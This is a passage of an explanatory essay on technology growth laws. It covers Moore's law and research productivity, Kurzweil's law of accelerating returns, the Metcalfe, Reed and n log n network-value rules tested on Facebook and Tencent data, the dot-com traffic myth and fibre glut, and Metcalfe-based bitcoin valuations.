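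A simple model, which isn't theirs, suggests what would have happened without the extra researchers. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold fall in productivity takes about 42 years, in which density doubles 21 times and grows about two million-fold. Suppose that each doubling makes the next one harder by the same proportion. Research productivity then falls in proportion to N^(−0.2), where N is density relative to the start. If research effort had stayed constant, density would have followed

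N = (1 + 0.2gt)^5, with g = (ln 2)/2

and grown only about 900-fold in 42 years. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. In this model, the exponential exists only because research effort also grew exponentially.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times the original density. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people than the first doubling did, though each researcher now adds far more density in absolute terms than in 1970.

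The objection changes how to interpret the 18-fold rise, but the warning for forecasters still holds. A company that wants the next doubling on schedule has to pay for more research, and if budgets stop growing, the trend will probably slow. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts a similar disagreement over whether AI's help with AI research can offset diminishing returns.

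### How S-curves add up to an exponential

An industry can also keep growing exponentially by replacing one technology with another. Suppose that each technology follows an S-curve, that a new one arrives every ten years, and that its ceiling is ten times as high as the last. If the sequence extends far enough into the past and future, each technology will be at the same stage as its predecessor was ten years earlier, but at ten times the level. The total therefore grows tenfold every ten years. Growth may speed up and slow down within each decade, but the long-run trend is exponential.

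Stacked S-curves produce an exponential only if each new ceiling is a multiple of the last. If each new technology added only as much as the one before, the total would grow linearly, and if no successor arrived, it would level off. Stacked S-curves explain how exponential growth can continue after individual technologies level off, but not why new ones should arrive at regular intervals or be better by a constant factor.

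S-curves can also multiply together, as chip area, line width and clever design did in Moore's 1975 account. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection. After that, the curves flatten one at a time, each reducing the growth rate, until growth stops. New breakthroughs would then be needed to restart it.

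Up close, progress often looks less steady, with large jumps followed by pauses. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to follow 29 characteristics of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted an advance when the level reached by the top 1% of products beat its previous record by at least 26%. In 78% of cases, no further advance of that size followed in the next year. Their threshold leaves out small, regular gains, so this finding covers only large improvements.

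They then tried to forecast advances in 204 characteristics. Forecasts that included information about competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale were no better than forecasts based on the past record alone. A long-run growth rate may therefore be a useful average even when the date of the next advance is hard to predict.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a much larger theory on successive technologies. He presented it in the essay *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and summarised its logic in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

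1. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, which people or nature use to create the next stage. Biological evolution created humans, and humans created technology, so both belong to one process.
2. Because of this feedback, the rate of progress rises exponentially.
3. Computing has grown exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth.
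4. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to follow flat chips.
5. Computing will therefore become powerful enough for machines to match and then greatly exceed human intelligence.

Kurzweil expected an AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He predicted that by 2045 people would merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold, an event he calls the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word to the point at which a mathematical function goes to infinity. In 2010, Kurzweil put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86%, but some independent estimates are much lower.

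Feedback does not always produce exponential growth. If a technology's level, N, improves at a speed proportional to N^a, growth is exponential when a is exactly 1, faster when a is greater than 1 (hyperbolic growth has a = 2) and slower when a is between 0 and 1. All three cases involve feedback. The model of chip research above, with constant effort, has a = 0.8. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore requires research effort to keep growing, or new technologies to make ideas easier to find again. Some evidence supports him. Nagy and colleagues cite work showing that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

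*The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002) plots 49 famous computing devices of the past century on a logarithmic chart as evidence that one technology will replace another. The devices span five successive technologies, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that a sixth will follow. Defenders of the forecast answer that physics leaves plenty of room for improvement, and one cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. That makes a low physical limit unlikely, but it doesn't show how fast engineers will make progress.

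According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen argued that more computing power isn't enough for human-level AI, which also needs software, and that scientists were unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045. He was right about the need for software, but understanding the brain has turned out to matter less than he thought, because developers now build capable systems by training them on text.

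The Australian economist John Quiggin accepted more of Kurzweil's case than most critics, but questioned what it would mean for the economy. He published *Singularity draft review* in 2005 and reposted it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. Quiggin observed that progress outside computing had been slow. His example was his copy of Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's time.

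He thought only the appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously, and that the outcome there depended on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond when the price falls. At price p and elasticity ε, the quantity bought is proportional to p^(−ε), so total spending is proportional to p^(1 − ε). Over twenty years of Moore's law, the price might fall a thousandfold. Spending would then halve if the elasticity were 0.9, double if it were 1.1, and grow about 32-fold if it were 1.5.

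If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and matters less and less to economic growth. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, which then begins to grow at the pace of computing. Growth continues as before only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought it was slightly above 1 in 2005. It might stay there partly because some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computation for each equal improvement.

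Quiggin's argument is about the economic effects of cheap computation, so it can't support the claim in his 2026 subtitle that superhuman AI is 20 years away. He reposted the review again that November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction about the AI boom. In that version, he considered whether AI agents would take over the economy or would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unaffected. He found the more limited outcome slightly more plausible, but added that nobody could be sure.

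## What did Metcalfe's law claim, and does a network's value grow as the square of its users?

Metcalfe's law describes what a technology is worth to its users, whereas Moore's law and Wright's law describe how its cost falls. It started as a way to sell network cards. Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a method of linking nearby computers, at Xerox's research centre in 1973 and later founded 3Com to sell it. According to *Increasing Returns*, he came up with the idea that a network's value equals the square of its number of users after repeatedly failing to get small networks to work.

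In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe (2006) recalls the 35 mm slide he used around 1980 to persuade customers to try larger networks. On the slide, a network's cost rose in proportion to its number of users, while its value rose with the square of that number, so a network was worth more than it cost only once it was large enough.

The writer George Gilder named the law in *Metcalf's Law and Legacy*, published in Forbes ASAP in September 1993. He wrote that connecting n machines, whether computers, phones or cars, yields n squared "potential value". His version left out the cost curve, and so did not address how large a network has to be for its value to exceed its cost.

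### Counting connections

In a network of n users, each user can connect to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible connections is

n(n − 1)/2

Two users have 1 possible connection, four have 6 and eight have 28. A large network of n users has about n²/2 possible connections, so its value grows as the square of the number of users if every connection is worth the same amount.

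Critical mass is the size above which value exceeds cost. Metcalfe wrote cost as CN and value as AN², where N is the number of users, C is the cost of connecting one user and A is a constant for the value of connections. The two are equal when

N = C/A

3Com sold its first Ethernet card in 1980 for $5,000. If A were $50, critical mass would be 100 users. A network of 50 would cost $250,000 and be worth $125,000, while one of 200 would cost $1 million and be worth $2 million. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, which would have lowered critical mass to 20 users. Metcalfe combined the two laws by reasoning that if C halves every two years under Moore's law, so does critical mass. He thought A had also risen, because early Ethernet users could only share printers and disks and exchange emails, while later users had the web.

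The squared growth in Metcalfe's law depends on the premise that all connections are equally valuable. Yoo (2015) points out in *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and the Theory of Optimal Interoperability* that under this premise the returns to size never run out, since each new user adds more value than the one before. Valuing a network at $50 times the square of its users is reasonable for an office, but it would make a network of 2 billion people worth $200 quintillion, more than a million times the world's annual economic output.

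Metcalfe acknowledged this problem in a 1995 column, long before the law was widely criticized. Yoo quotes him as writing that someone able to reach 50 million people might not have much to talk about with each of them.

### Broadcasts and groups

Sarnoff's law, named after the American broadcasting executive David Sarnoff, holds that the value of a broadcast network is proportional to its audience, n. Viewers don't connect to each other, so a new viewer adds nothing for the existing ones.

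Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, counted groups instead of pairs. Each of n users can be in or out of a group, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Excluding the empty group and the n groups with only one member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups. Three people can form three pairs and one group of three. Reed argued that networks with mailing lists, chat rooms or auction communities therefore have a source of value that grows as 2ⁿ, a rule known as Reed's law.

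The table compares these rules with Metcalfe's and with n log n, which Odlyzko and Tilly proposed as an alternative in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005). Logarithms are base 2. The values are in arbitrary units, so only the growth within each column matters.

| Users | Sarnoff: n | Odlyzko and Tilly: n log n | Metcalfe: n² | Reed: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 86 | 400 | about 1 million |
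| 50 | 50 | 282 | 2,500 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | 100 | 664 | 10,000 | about 10^30 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 million | 1 trillion | about 10^301,030 |

Reed did not claim that groups were the only source of value. He wrote the total as

aN + bN² + c2^N

with one term each for broadcasts, pairs and groups. Even if c is tiny, the last term eventually exceeds the other two. But this holds only if c stays the same as the network grows, which requires the average possible group to remain equally valuable. In a network of 50 people, each person could belong to about 560 trillion groups, and admitting one more person would double the network's value. Reed himself noted that users' money and attention grow only in proportion to N, so what they can pay for a network can't keep up with its potential value.

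He had a better answer to the complaint that people never use most of their connections. Some customers buy a phone that can call only the emergency number, and hope never to call it. An unused connection can therefore have value, much as a financial option does. But this doesn't show that a user's millionth connection is worth as much as the tenth.

### The case for n log n

Odlyzko and Tilly, joined by Bob Briscoe, brought their argument to a wider audience in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*, the July 2006 cover story of IEEE Spectrum. Their basic objection was that people don't use most of the connections in a large network, so it makes no sense to value them all equally. The blog post *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) quotes the article's main passages.

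Studies of communication support the first half of this argument. Yoo cites findings that the average American phoned only five people more than once in a month, and that the average Facebook user exchanged personal messages with no more than six people.

To replace the premise of equal value, Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly used Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for ranked lists. If a user ranks all contacts by value, the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value of the network to that user is then proportional to

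1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

which is approximately the natural logarithm of n (plus a constant of about 0.58). Adding this up over n users gives n log n.

The result is sensitive to how quickly contacts lose value down the list. If the kth contact were worth 1/√k as much as the first, the network's value would grow as n^1.5. If it were worth 1/k², all the contacts together could never be worth more than about 1.64 times the best one, and the network's value would grow only as n, as in Sarnoff's law. Zipf's law lies at the boundary between these cases. Briscoe and colleagues offered it as a rule of thumb, so their argument against n² is stronger than their argument for n log n. *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) found in simulations that the value of random networks lay between n log n and n².

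Suppose that a network grows from one million to two million users. Under Metcalfe's law its value is multiplied by 4. Under n log n it is multiplied by

2 × ln(2,000,000)/ln(1,000,000) = 2 × 14.51/13.82 ≈ 2.1

The value per user therefore doubles under Metcalfe's law but rises by only 5% under n log n. At this size, n log n is much closer to Sarnoff's law than to Metcalfe's.

The same difference appears when two networks merge. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) reports Odlyzko and Tilly's example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. Connecting them would raise their combined value by 5% if value grows as n log n, and by 100% if it grows as n².

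Briscoe and colleagues thought the history of networks fitted n log n better than Metcalfe's law. If connecting two networks were as profitable as Metcalfe's law implies, companies should have rushed to do it, yet many resisted for a long time. The law also implies that both sides gain equally, whatever their sizes. When a network of 1 million users joins one of 100,000, each user in the larger network gains 100,000 connections and each user in the smaller one gains 1 million, so each network gains 100 billion. Under n log n, the smaller network gains about 2.5 times as much in total as the larger one. Its value rises by 21%, compared with 0.7% for the larger network. This would explain why large networks often demand payment before they connect to small ones.

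But a large network may refuse to connect to a smaller one to win over its users, which would make sense under either rule. Yoo notes that connecting networks removes a reason to choose one over another. Templeton, in *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, a commentary on a draft of the Spectrum article, observed that isolated email networks had vanished while instant messaging networks mostly remained separate. Both kinds of network connect pairs of people in much the same way, so a formula based only on the number of users can't explain why one merged and the other didn't.

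### Metcalfe's reply

Metcalfe answered within weeks. He conceded that nobody, including him, had evaluated his law numerically, and called it "a vision thing" that applied mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. He also suggested that A, the factor multiplying n², might fall beyond a certain network size. But he would stick with n² until his critics fitted their formula to real networks, which they hadn't done either.

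His sales argument also works if a network's value grows as n log n. If a user's best contact is worth $1,000 and the values of the others follow Zipf's law, a network breaks even at 84 users when cards cost $5,000 each, and at two users when they cost $1,000. The argument on the slide requires only that value per user rise with the size of the network while cost per user stays the same, not that total value grow as the square of the number of users.

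### Fitting the law to Facebook and Tencent

Metcalfe (2013) took up his own challenge in an article for the fortieth anniversary of Ethernet. He used Facebook's annual revenue as a stand-in for the network's value and its monthly active users as n. The data from 2004 to 2013 fitted the square law well. He also modelled the growth in users with a logistic S-curve, which he called a netoid.

Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, extended the test to Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They compared the formulas of Sarnoff, Odlyzko, Metcalfe and Reed, and Metcalfe's had by far the smallest error for both companies. Each formula had one adjustable constant, such as *a* in Metcalfe's V = *a*n², chosen to minimise the squared errors.

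Two of them, Zhang and Xu, repeated the exercise with later data in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (2023), adding formulas based on n³ and n⁴. They found that Metcalfe's law was not the best fit. The table gives the typical error of four of the formulas as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest revenue.

| Data | n | n log n | n² | n³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
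| Facebook, 2004–2013 | 9.56 | 9.00 | 2.68 | 6.45 |
| Tencent, 2003–2013 | 12.92 | 12.14 | 1.21 | 7.56 |
| Facebook, 2004–2020 | 14.84 | 14.32 | 5.65 | 2.55 |
| Tencent, 2003–2019 | 16.85 | 16.43 | 10.91 | 8.48 |

An n⁴ law fit Tencent's full record even better, with an error of 7.73%. The cube law began to fit better than the square law in 2014 for Facebook and in 2017 for Tencent. Zhang and Xu suggest that large social networks also draw value from subgroups, as Reed proposed, which would put the true rule between n² and 2ⁿ.

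Their figures also allow a stricter test, fitting the formulas to Facebook's data up to 2013 and using them to forecast revenue in 2020. With the actual 2.8 billion users of 2020, n log n gives about $22 billion, n² gives $39 billion and n³ gives $98 billion. Facebook's revenue was $86 billion. The formula that best fitted the data up to 2013 was too low by more than half, while n³, which had fitted worse, came much closer.

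The netoid did no better as a forecast. In the 2015 study, the curve for Facebook levelled off at 1.45 billion users. Refitted to data up to 2020, it levelled off at 3.03 billion.

### What the fits can show

Users and revenue both rose over time, which creates the same problem that Sahal identified with Moore's and Wright's laws. If the number of users grows exponentially at rate g and revenue at rate r, then

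V ∝ n^(r/g)

whatever the reason for either trend. Revenue that grows twice as fast as the number of users will produce a perfect square law, even if the users never interact.

The exponent also changes with the period. From 2013 to 2020, Facebook's users multiplied by 2.3 and its revenue by 10.9, which gives an exponent of 2.9. Tencent's figures for 2013 and 2019 give an exponent of 3.5. Under Metcalfe's law, revenue per user should have grown in proportion to the number of users. At Facebook it grew about twice as much, from $6.40 to $30.70.

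Tencent's last year of data separates the effect of users from the effect of time, because its user count fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019. The square law implies a 2% fall in revenue, but revenue rose by 19%. Zhang and Xu suggest that each user may have created more value or that Tencent may have turned more of the value into revenue, either of which could change revenue without any change in the number of users.

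Revenue is a particularly awkward measure of value for Facebook. Advertising brought in 97.9% of the company's revenue in 2020, so the figure reflects what advertisers paid rather than what the service was worth to its users, who paid nothing. If Facebook shows more advertisements or targets them better, revenue can rise even though the network is worth no more to its users. Conversely, Reed's point about money and attention implies that users' limited budgets could hold revenue down even if the network's potential value kept growing as n².

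The companies' reported figures also don't correspond to single networks. Facebook's revenue includes Instagram, but its user count covers only Facebook and Messenger. Tencent's count adds QQ and WeChat users together, most of them in China, and exceeds the country's population of about 1.4 billion, so it must count many people twice.

Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, pointed out that a social network may become more valuable because it offers more and better services, and not only because it has more users. He added a measure of quality, the company's cost per user, and removed Tencent's revenue from businesses unrelated to its social network. In his results, Metcalfe's law outperformed its rivals by an even clearer margin. But when Zhang and Xu added the same measure to their longer record, the formulas based on n, n log n and n² all failed because some of their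 coefficients turned negative, which would mean that more users or higher quality reduced revenue. Removing the unrelated revenue delayed Tencent's switch to the cube law by only a year.

The findings on cost fit the original slide less well than those on value. Metcalfe's argument needs cost to rise in proportion to n, so that value can overtake it. Zhang, Liu and Xu found that the costs of both companies had grown as n², and with later data the best fit was n³. If cost and value grow at the same rate, their ratio never changes and there is no critical mass. This result probably reflects the measure more than the networks, because the studies define cost as revenue minus profit. If a company spends a steady share of its revenue, its cost and revenue will follow the same curve.

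Results for other companies are mixed. Zhang and Xu found that n² fitted best for Weibo, a Chinese social network, in most periods they tried. For LinkedIn, n log n fitted best until 2017 and n² afterwards. They took these results as evidence that Metcalfe's law applies widely, but if the law were stable, the best-fitting formula shouldn't change when the period moves by a few years.

*Networks revenues and enterprise value* found that Metcalfe's law fitted Facebook best but that Sarnoff's fitted Netflix, whose subscribers watch films and don't connect to each other. So an internet company's growth doesn't automatically follow a square law. But Netflix charges each subscriber a fee, and a business with fairly stable fees will have revenue roughly proportional to its number of subscribers, with or without network effects.

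*Network Effects in Facebook* estimated the company's value from 2011 to 2017 and found, like Zhang and Xu, that value per user rose faster than Metcalfe's law implies. It attributed this to strong network effects, though rising advertising income per user would produce the same pattern. *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* (2023) derived the square law from a model of growing networks, but relied on the Facebook and Tencent data to validate it. The short essay *Metcalfe's Law* also used those data to reject Odlyzko and Tilly's argument, but warned that the constants are so small that a network might have to become enormous before the effect matters.

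These studies make it hard to defend n log n as a description of revenue at Facebook or Tencent, since revenue per user rose far more than n log n predicts. They don't show that adding users caused the rise. A better test would compare networks of different sizes over the same period that offer the same service and earn money in the same way, or follow one network whose size changed for reasons unrelated to its quality.

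### When more users make a network worse

All four formulas in the first table imply that a new user always adds value. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* describes how a network can instead become saturated. Napster, a service for sharing music files, had about 5 million users in early 2000. New users added value by bringing new songs, but once most songs were available, another user was unlikely to add any.

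Templeton thought discussion groups could lose value as they grew. Larger groups attract more spam and more quarrels, and nobody can read 500 opinions, even if all of them are good. He gave the example of a community where people ask questions. If each member has a 1% chance of knowing the answer to a question, a community of 100 can answer 63% of questions and one of 500 can answer 99%. Beyond that, new members bring more questions to read but hardly any more answers, and the people who know most may stop reading.

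On this account, value would rise to a peak and then fall. Metcalfe allowed for this when he suggested that A might decline with size. Templeton thought where the peak fell would depend on what the network was for and how well moderators and software could filter it.

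## How were the two laws used to explain the web, from the dot-com boom to Web3?

Moore's law originally described chips, and Metcalfe made his slide about a decade before the first web page. Investors and writers later used both laws to explain why the web was growing and what it would be worth. They did this in three periods, now usually called Web 1.0, Web 2.0 and Web3.

### Three labels

Web 1.0 means the web of the 1990s, where companies and hobbyists published pages and most other people just read them. Hardly anyone used the name at the time. It spread later as a contrast to Web 2.0. The designer Darcy DiNucci used the phrase "Web 2.0" in a 1999 magazine article, and the publisher O'Reilly Media made it popular.

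O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* (2005) traces the popular use of the term "Web 2.0" to a brainstorming session for a conference. Dale Dougherty, a vice president at O'Reilly's company, remarked that the web was more important than ever despite the dot-com crash, and that the surviving companies seemed to have some things in common. The first Web 2.0 conference took place in October 2004. The organisers defined the term by example, classing Britannica Online and publishing as Web 1.0, and Wikipedia and participation as Web 2.0.

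Tim O'Reilly, the company's founder, conceded that many firms were using the name "Web 2.0" as a marketing buzzword without understanding it. He also used it loosely himself. He listed Napster and BitTorrent under Web 2.0, although neither was a web application, and he called DoubleClick and Akamai, both on his Web 1.0 list, pioneers of Web 2.0.

Gavin Wood, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote about "Web 3.0" in 2014. He wanted online services to run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, so that users wouldn't have to trust a few large companies. Others had already used the name for a different project, a web with data that machines could interpret. The spelling "Web3" became popular in 2021, when venture capital firms were promoting the cryptocurrency companies they had invested in.

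### Gilder, Kelly and the value of visitors

George Gilder, who had named Metcalfe's law, expected telecommunications to have its own version of Moore's law. In *Computing, Communication, and Cognition*, a set of teaching slides, Wilson (2012) gives the rule that computing power doubles every 18 months and communications capacity every six. At those rates, computing power would grow 16-fold in six years and communications capacity 4,096-fold.

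Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired magazine, built a theory of business on Metcalfe's law. Like Reed, he argued in *Increasing Returns* that n² understated a network's value, but he considered the precise arithmetic unimportant. He emphasized a feedback loop in which a network's value attracts new members, who make it more valuable. Kelly gave this loop no time scale and no limit. It gave every company the same reason to expect rapid growth, even when several were competing for the same users.

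On this reasoning, a company should grow first and make money later, and investors began to value websites by their number of visitors, or "eyeballs". If value grew as n², a site with 10 million visitors would be worth 100 times as much as one with 1 million, which could justify spending heavily to attract visitors. But visitors to a news site or an online shop rarely interact with each other, so Sarnoff's law, under which value is proportional to the size of the audience, would have been a better guide for most dot-coms.

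Visitor numbers were also a poor guide to which companies would succeed. A June 2000 chart in Wilson's slides ranks 20 web companies, with AOL first and Time Warner's sites eleventh. AOL had agreed to buy Time Warner that January, and the merged company reported a loss of almost $100 billion for 2002. Google, then less than two years old, isn't on the chart.

Metcalfe was more pessimistic than the people who cited his law. In December 1995 he predicted in the trade magazine InfoWorld that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996, partly because it would run out of capacity. He promised to eat his words if he was wrong. At a web conference in April 1997, he blended the column with some liquid and ate it. The network had been under real strain, with traffic growing about tenfold a year, but operators kept it running.

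### Doubling every 100 days

*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, attributes that surge in traffic to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which brought the general public online. The surge gave rise to the most damaging statistic of the boom, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. A 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi cited this estimate, which came from the chief scientist of UUNet, a large network operator owned by WorldCom. Growth had already slowed by then.

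The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated the claim in 1998, and an Associated Press story about the report opened with it. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) traced the report's claim to a telephone interview with someone at the research firm J.D. Power. Elsewhere the report credits UUNet, and Dreazen concluded that the government had no source other than WorldCom. WorldCom later said the figure referred to the capacity of its own network. People familiar with UUNet said the company had routinely counted capacity as traffic.

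Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, had for years questioned the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. With his colleague Kerry Coffman, he had estimated in *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998) that it was growing by about 100% a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to show that the popular claim was impossible. American backbone networks, the main long-distance links, carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million people online, each would have needed to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

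The table shows how much traffic would have grown in the four years after the surge ended, from the start of 1997 to the end of 2000.

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth factor over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Odlyzko) | 2 | 16 |
| 6 months (Gilder's rule for capacity) | 4 | 256 |
| 100 days | 12.5 | about 25,000 |
| 3 months | 16 | 65,536 |

Odlyzko's estimate was rough. Most operators kept their traffic figures secret, so some of the evidence was circumstantial, and he used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, but even that rate, which means tripling every year, would have produced only an 81-fold increase over the four years.

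His best-documented example was the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, its traffic grew by a steady 88% a year. When the operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic jumped briefly and then returned to its usual rate of growth. Capacity grew by 165% a year, doubling about every eight and a half months, so the link was much emptier by the end. Gilder's rule was therefore roughly right for capacity on this link, but the extra capacity didn't create matching demand.

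Odlyzko and Coffman proposed their own "Moore's law" for data traffic, a natural growth rate of about 100% a year. Odlyzko admitted that it had even less technical foundation than the original. It came from a mixture of technology, economics and people's habits.

Many engineers knew that the 100-day claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, what they had believed at the time, and summarised their replies on its mailing list. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that traffic was roughly doubling every year, but some kept quiet because they didn't want to embarrass a colleague in public. The claim was also useful in fights over budgets, because expansion plans got little scrutiny when people believed the internet was growing that fast.

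AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. When Odlyzko persuaded its managers in late 2000 that the true figure was about twofold, many of them seemed disappointed. This surprised him, because AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant the company was doubling its market share rather than falling behind.

### The fibre glut

Telecoms companies built networks for the growth they had been promised. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, which he took as proof that the supply of fibre couldn't meet demand. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of optical fibre worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and that only 5% of the fibre in the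 ground was active.

By 2002, according to Dreazen, American companies were using just 2.7% of their fibre. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level. Most long-haul data carriers, including Global Crossing, had filed for bankruptcy, and Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value. TaoSecurity quotes Odlyzko's estimate that $150 billion was wasted on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

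Some analysts doubted that there was a glut. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reported that they thought most routes between major cities were filling up quickly, and that the real problem was carriers pursuing growth at any cost. Few homes and businesses had fibre connections, so much of the potential demand couldn't reach the long-distance network. The Los Angeles Times (2002) also distinguished between regions, but expected the glut on heavily built routes, such as those between the United States and Europe, to last at least five years.

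The crash had other causes besides the false statistic. WorldCom also had more than $7.4 billion in accounting irregularities, and Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), pointed out to Dreazen that nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks. But the statistic made overbuilding look prudent. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, had written that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999, but in 2002 he told Dreazen that there had never been enough traffic to justify all the networks.

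### Web 2.0 and the platforms

Predictions about Web 2.0 relied less on growth rates and more on how companies would make use of their users. O'Reilly compared Netscape, which made the leading early web browser, with Google. Netscape planned to use its control of the browser market to sell expensive server software, but browsers and servers both became commodities. Google offered a service that depended on a huge database, and sold no software. O'Reilly argued that the value of such software was proportional to the scale and dynamism of the data it helped manage.

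In a later version of the essay, O'Reilly (2007) described services that get better as more people use them, creating network effects through what he called "an architecture of participation". Like Metcalfe's law, this idea held that value rises with the number of users, but it did not specify that value rises with the square of that number. Users could improve a service by contributing data even if they never contacted each other, so the argument applied to a search engine as well as to a social network.

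This forecast proved more accurate than those of the dot-com boom. Wikipedia, Google and Facebook became dominant by collecting what their users wrote, clicked on or shared. O'Reilly was less successful at naming individual winners. Of the other services on his Web 2.0 list, the photo site Flickr lost its lead, and the events site Upcoming closed in 2013.

Wilson credits network effects with Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista and with Facebook's over MySpace. Network effects may explain why the winners kept growing once they were ahead, but MySpace had more users than Facebook until 2008. Network effects should have widened MySpace's lead, so Facebook must have had some other advantage.

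Moore's law was less prominent, serving as a guide to what companies could afford to offer. A programmer who commented on a 2023 essay by the media scholar Dave Karpf recalled the database pioneer Jim Gray's advice to find something that is costly today but getting cheaper fast, and build a business that uses far too much of it. The programmer doubted that Moore's law explained companies such as Uber, whose profits depended more on driving out competitors than on cheaper computing.

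### Putting a price on bitcoin

Metcalfe's law had its most literal use in Web3. Bitcoin, the first major cryptocurrency, pays no interest and earns no profits, so investors couldn't value it like a bond or a company, but they could count its users. Advisor Perspectives' *Bitcoin and Metcalfe's Law* (28 November 2017) reasoned that bitcoin was a payment network and should therefore follow the law, while acknowledging that the price looked like a classic bubble. Bitcoin peaked at almost $20,000 three weeks later and then crashed.

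In *Metcalfe's Law as a Model for Bitcoin's Value*, Peterson (2018) compared bitcoin with the gettone, an Italian telephone token that people also used as money. His model based bitcoin's value on the number of possible pairs of users, which grows roughly with the square of the number of users. LeCompte's *Bitcoin Return Based on Supply and Demand Model* reports that Peterson's model accounted for 78% of the variation in price between December 2011 and September 2017. The figure rose to 98% when Peterson left out 2013 and 2014, when he thought manipulation had distorted the price. Leaving out the period when a model fits worst always improves the fit, so the 98% is weak evidence for the law.

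Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, estimated the exponent instead of assuming it. They compared bitcoin's total market value, p, with the number of addresses active each day, u, on 2,782 days between July 2010 and February 2018:

ln p = 1.51 + 1.69 ln u

With an exponent of 1.69, doubling the number of users multiplies the value by about 3.2, compared with 4 under Metcalfe's law. Wheatley and colleagues took this to mean that each user in a network of a million connects to about 10,000 others. But the exponent varied from below 2 in 83% of one-year periods to above 2.5 when they used only data from 2016 onwards.

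They also drew two lower "support" lines by eye, as a possible floor for the price. All three formulas implied that bitcoin was heavily overvalued in early 2018, when its market value was $170 billion.

| Formula | Implied value, early 2018 | Forecast for the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit, exponent 1.69 | $44 billion | $77 billion |
| Support line, exponent 1.75 | $22 billion | $39 billion |
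| Support line, exponent 2 | $33 billion | $64 billion |

Bitcoin ended 2018 with a market value of about $65 billion, so the warning was right and two of the three forecasts were close.

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. One user can have many addresses, so counting addresses doesn't give the number of users. User numbers and price both rose over time, so a close fit between them proves little, as with Facebook and Tencent. A rising price can also attract users, as well as the reverse, and they tried to correct for this by smoothing the user numbers.

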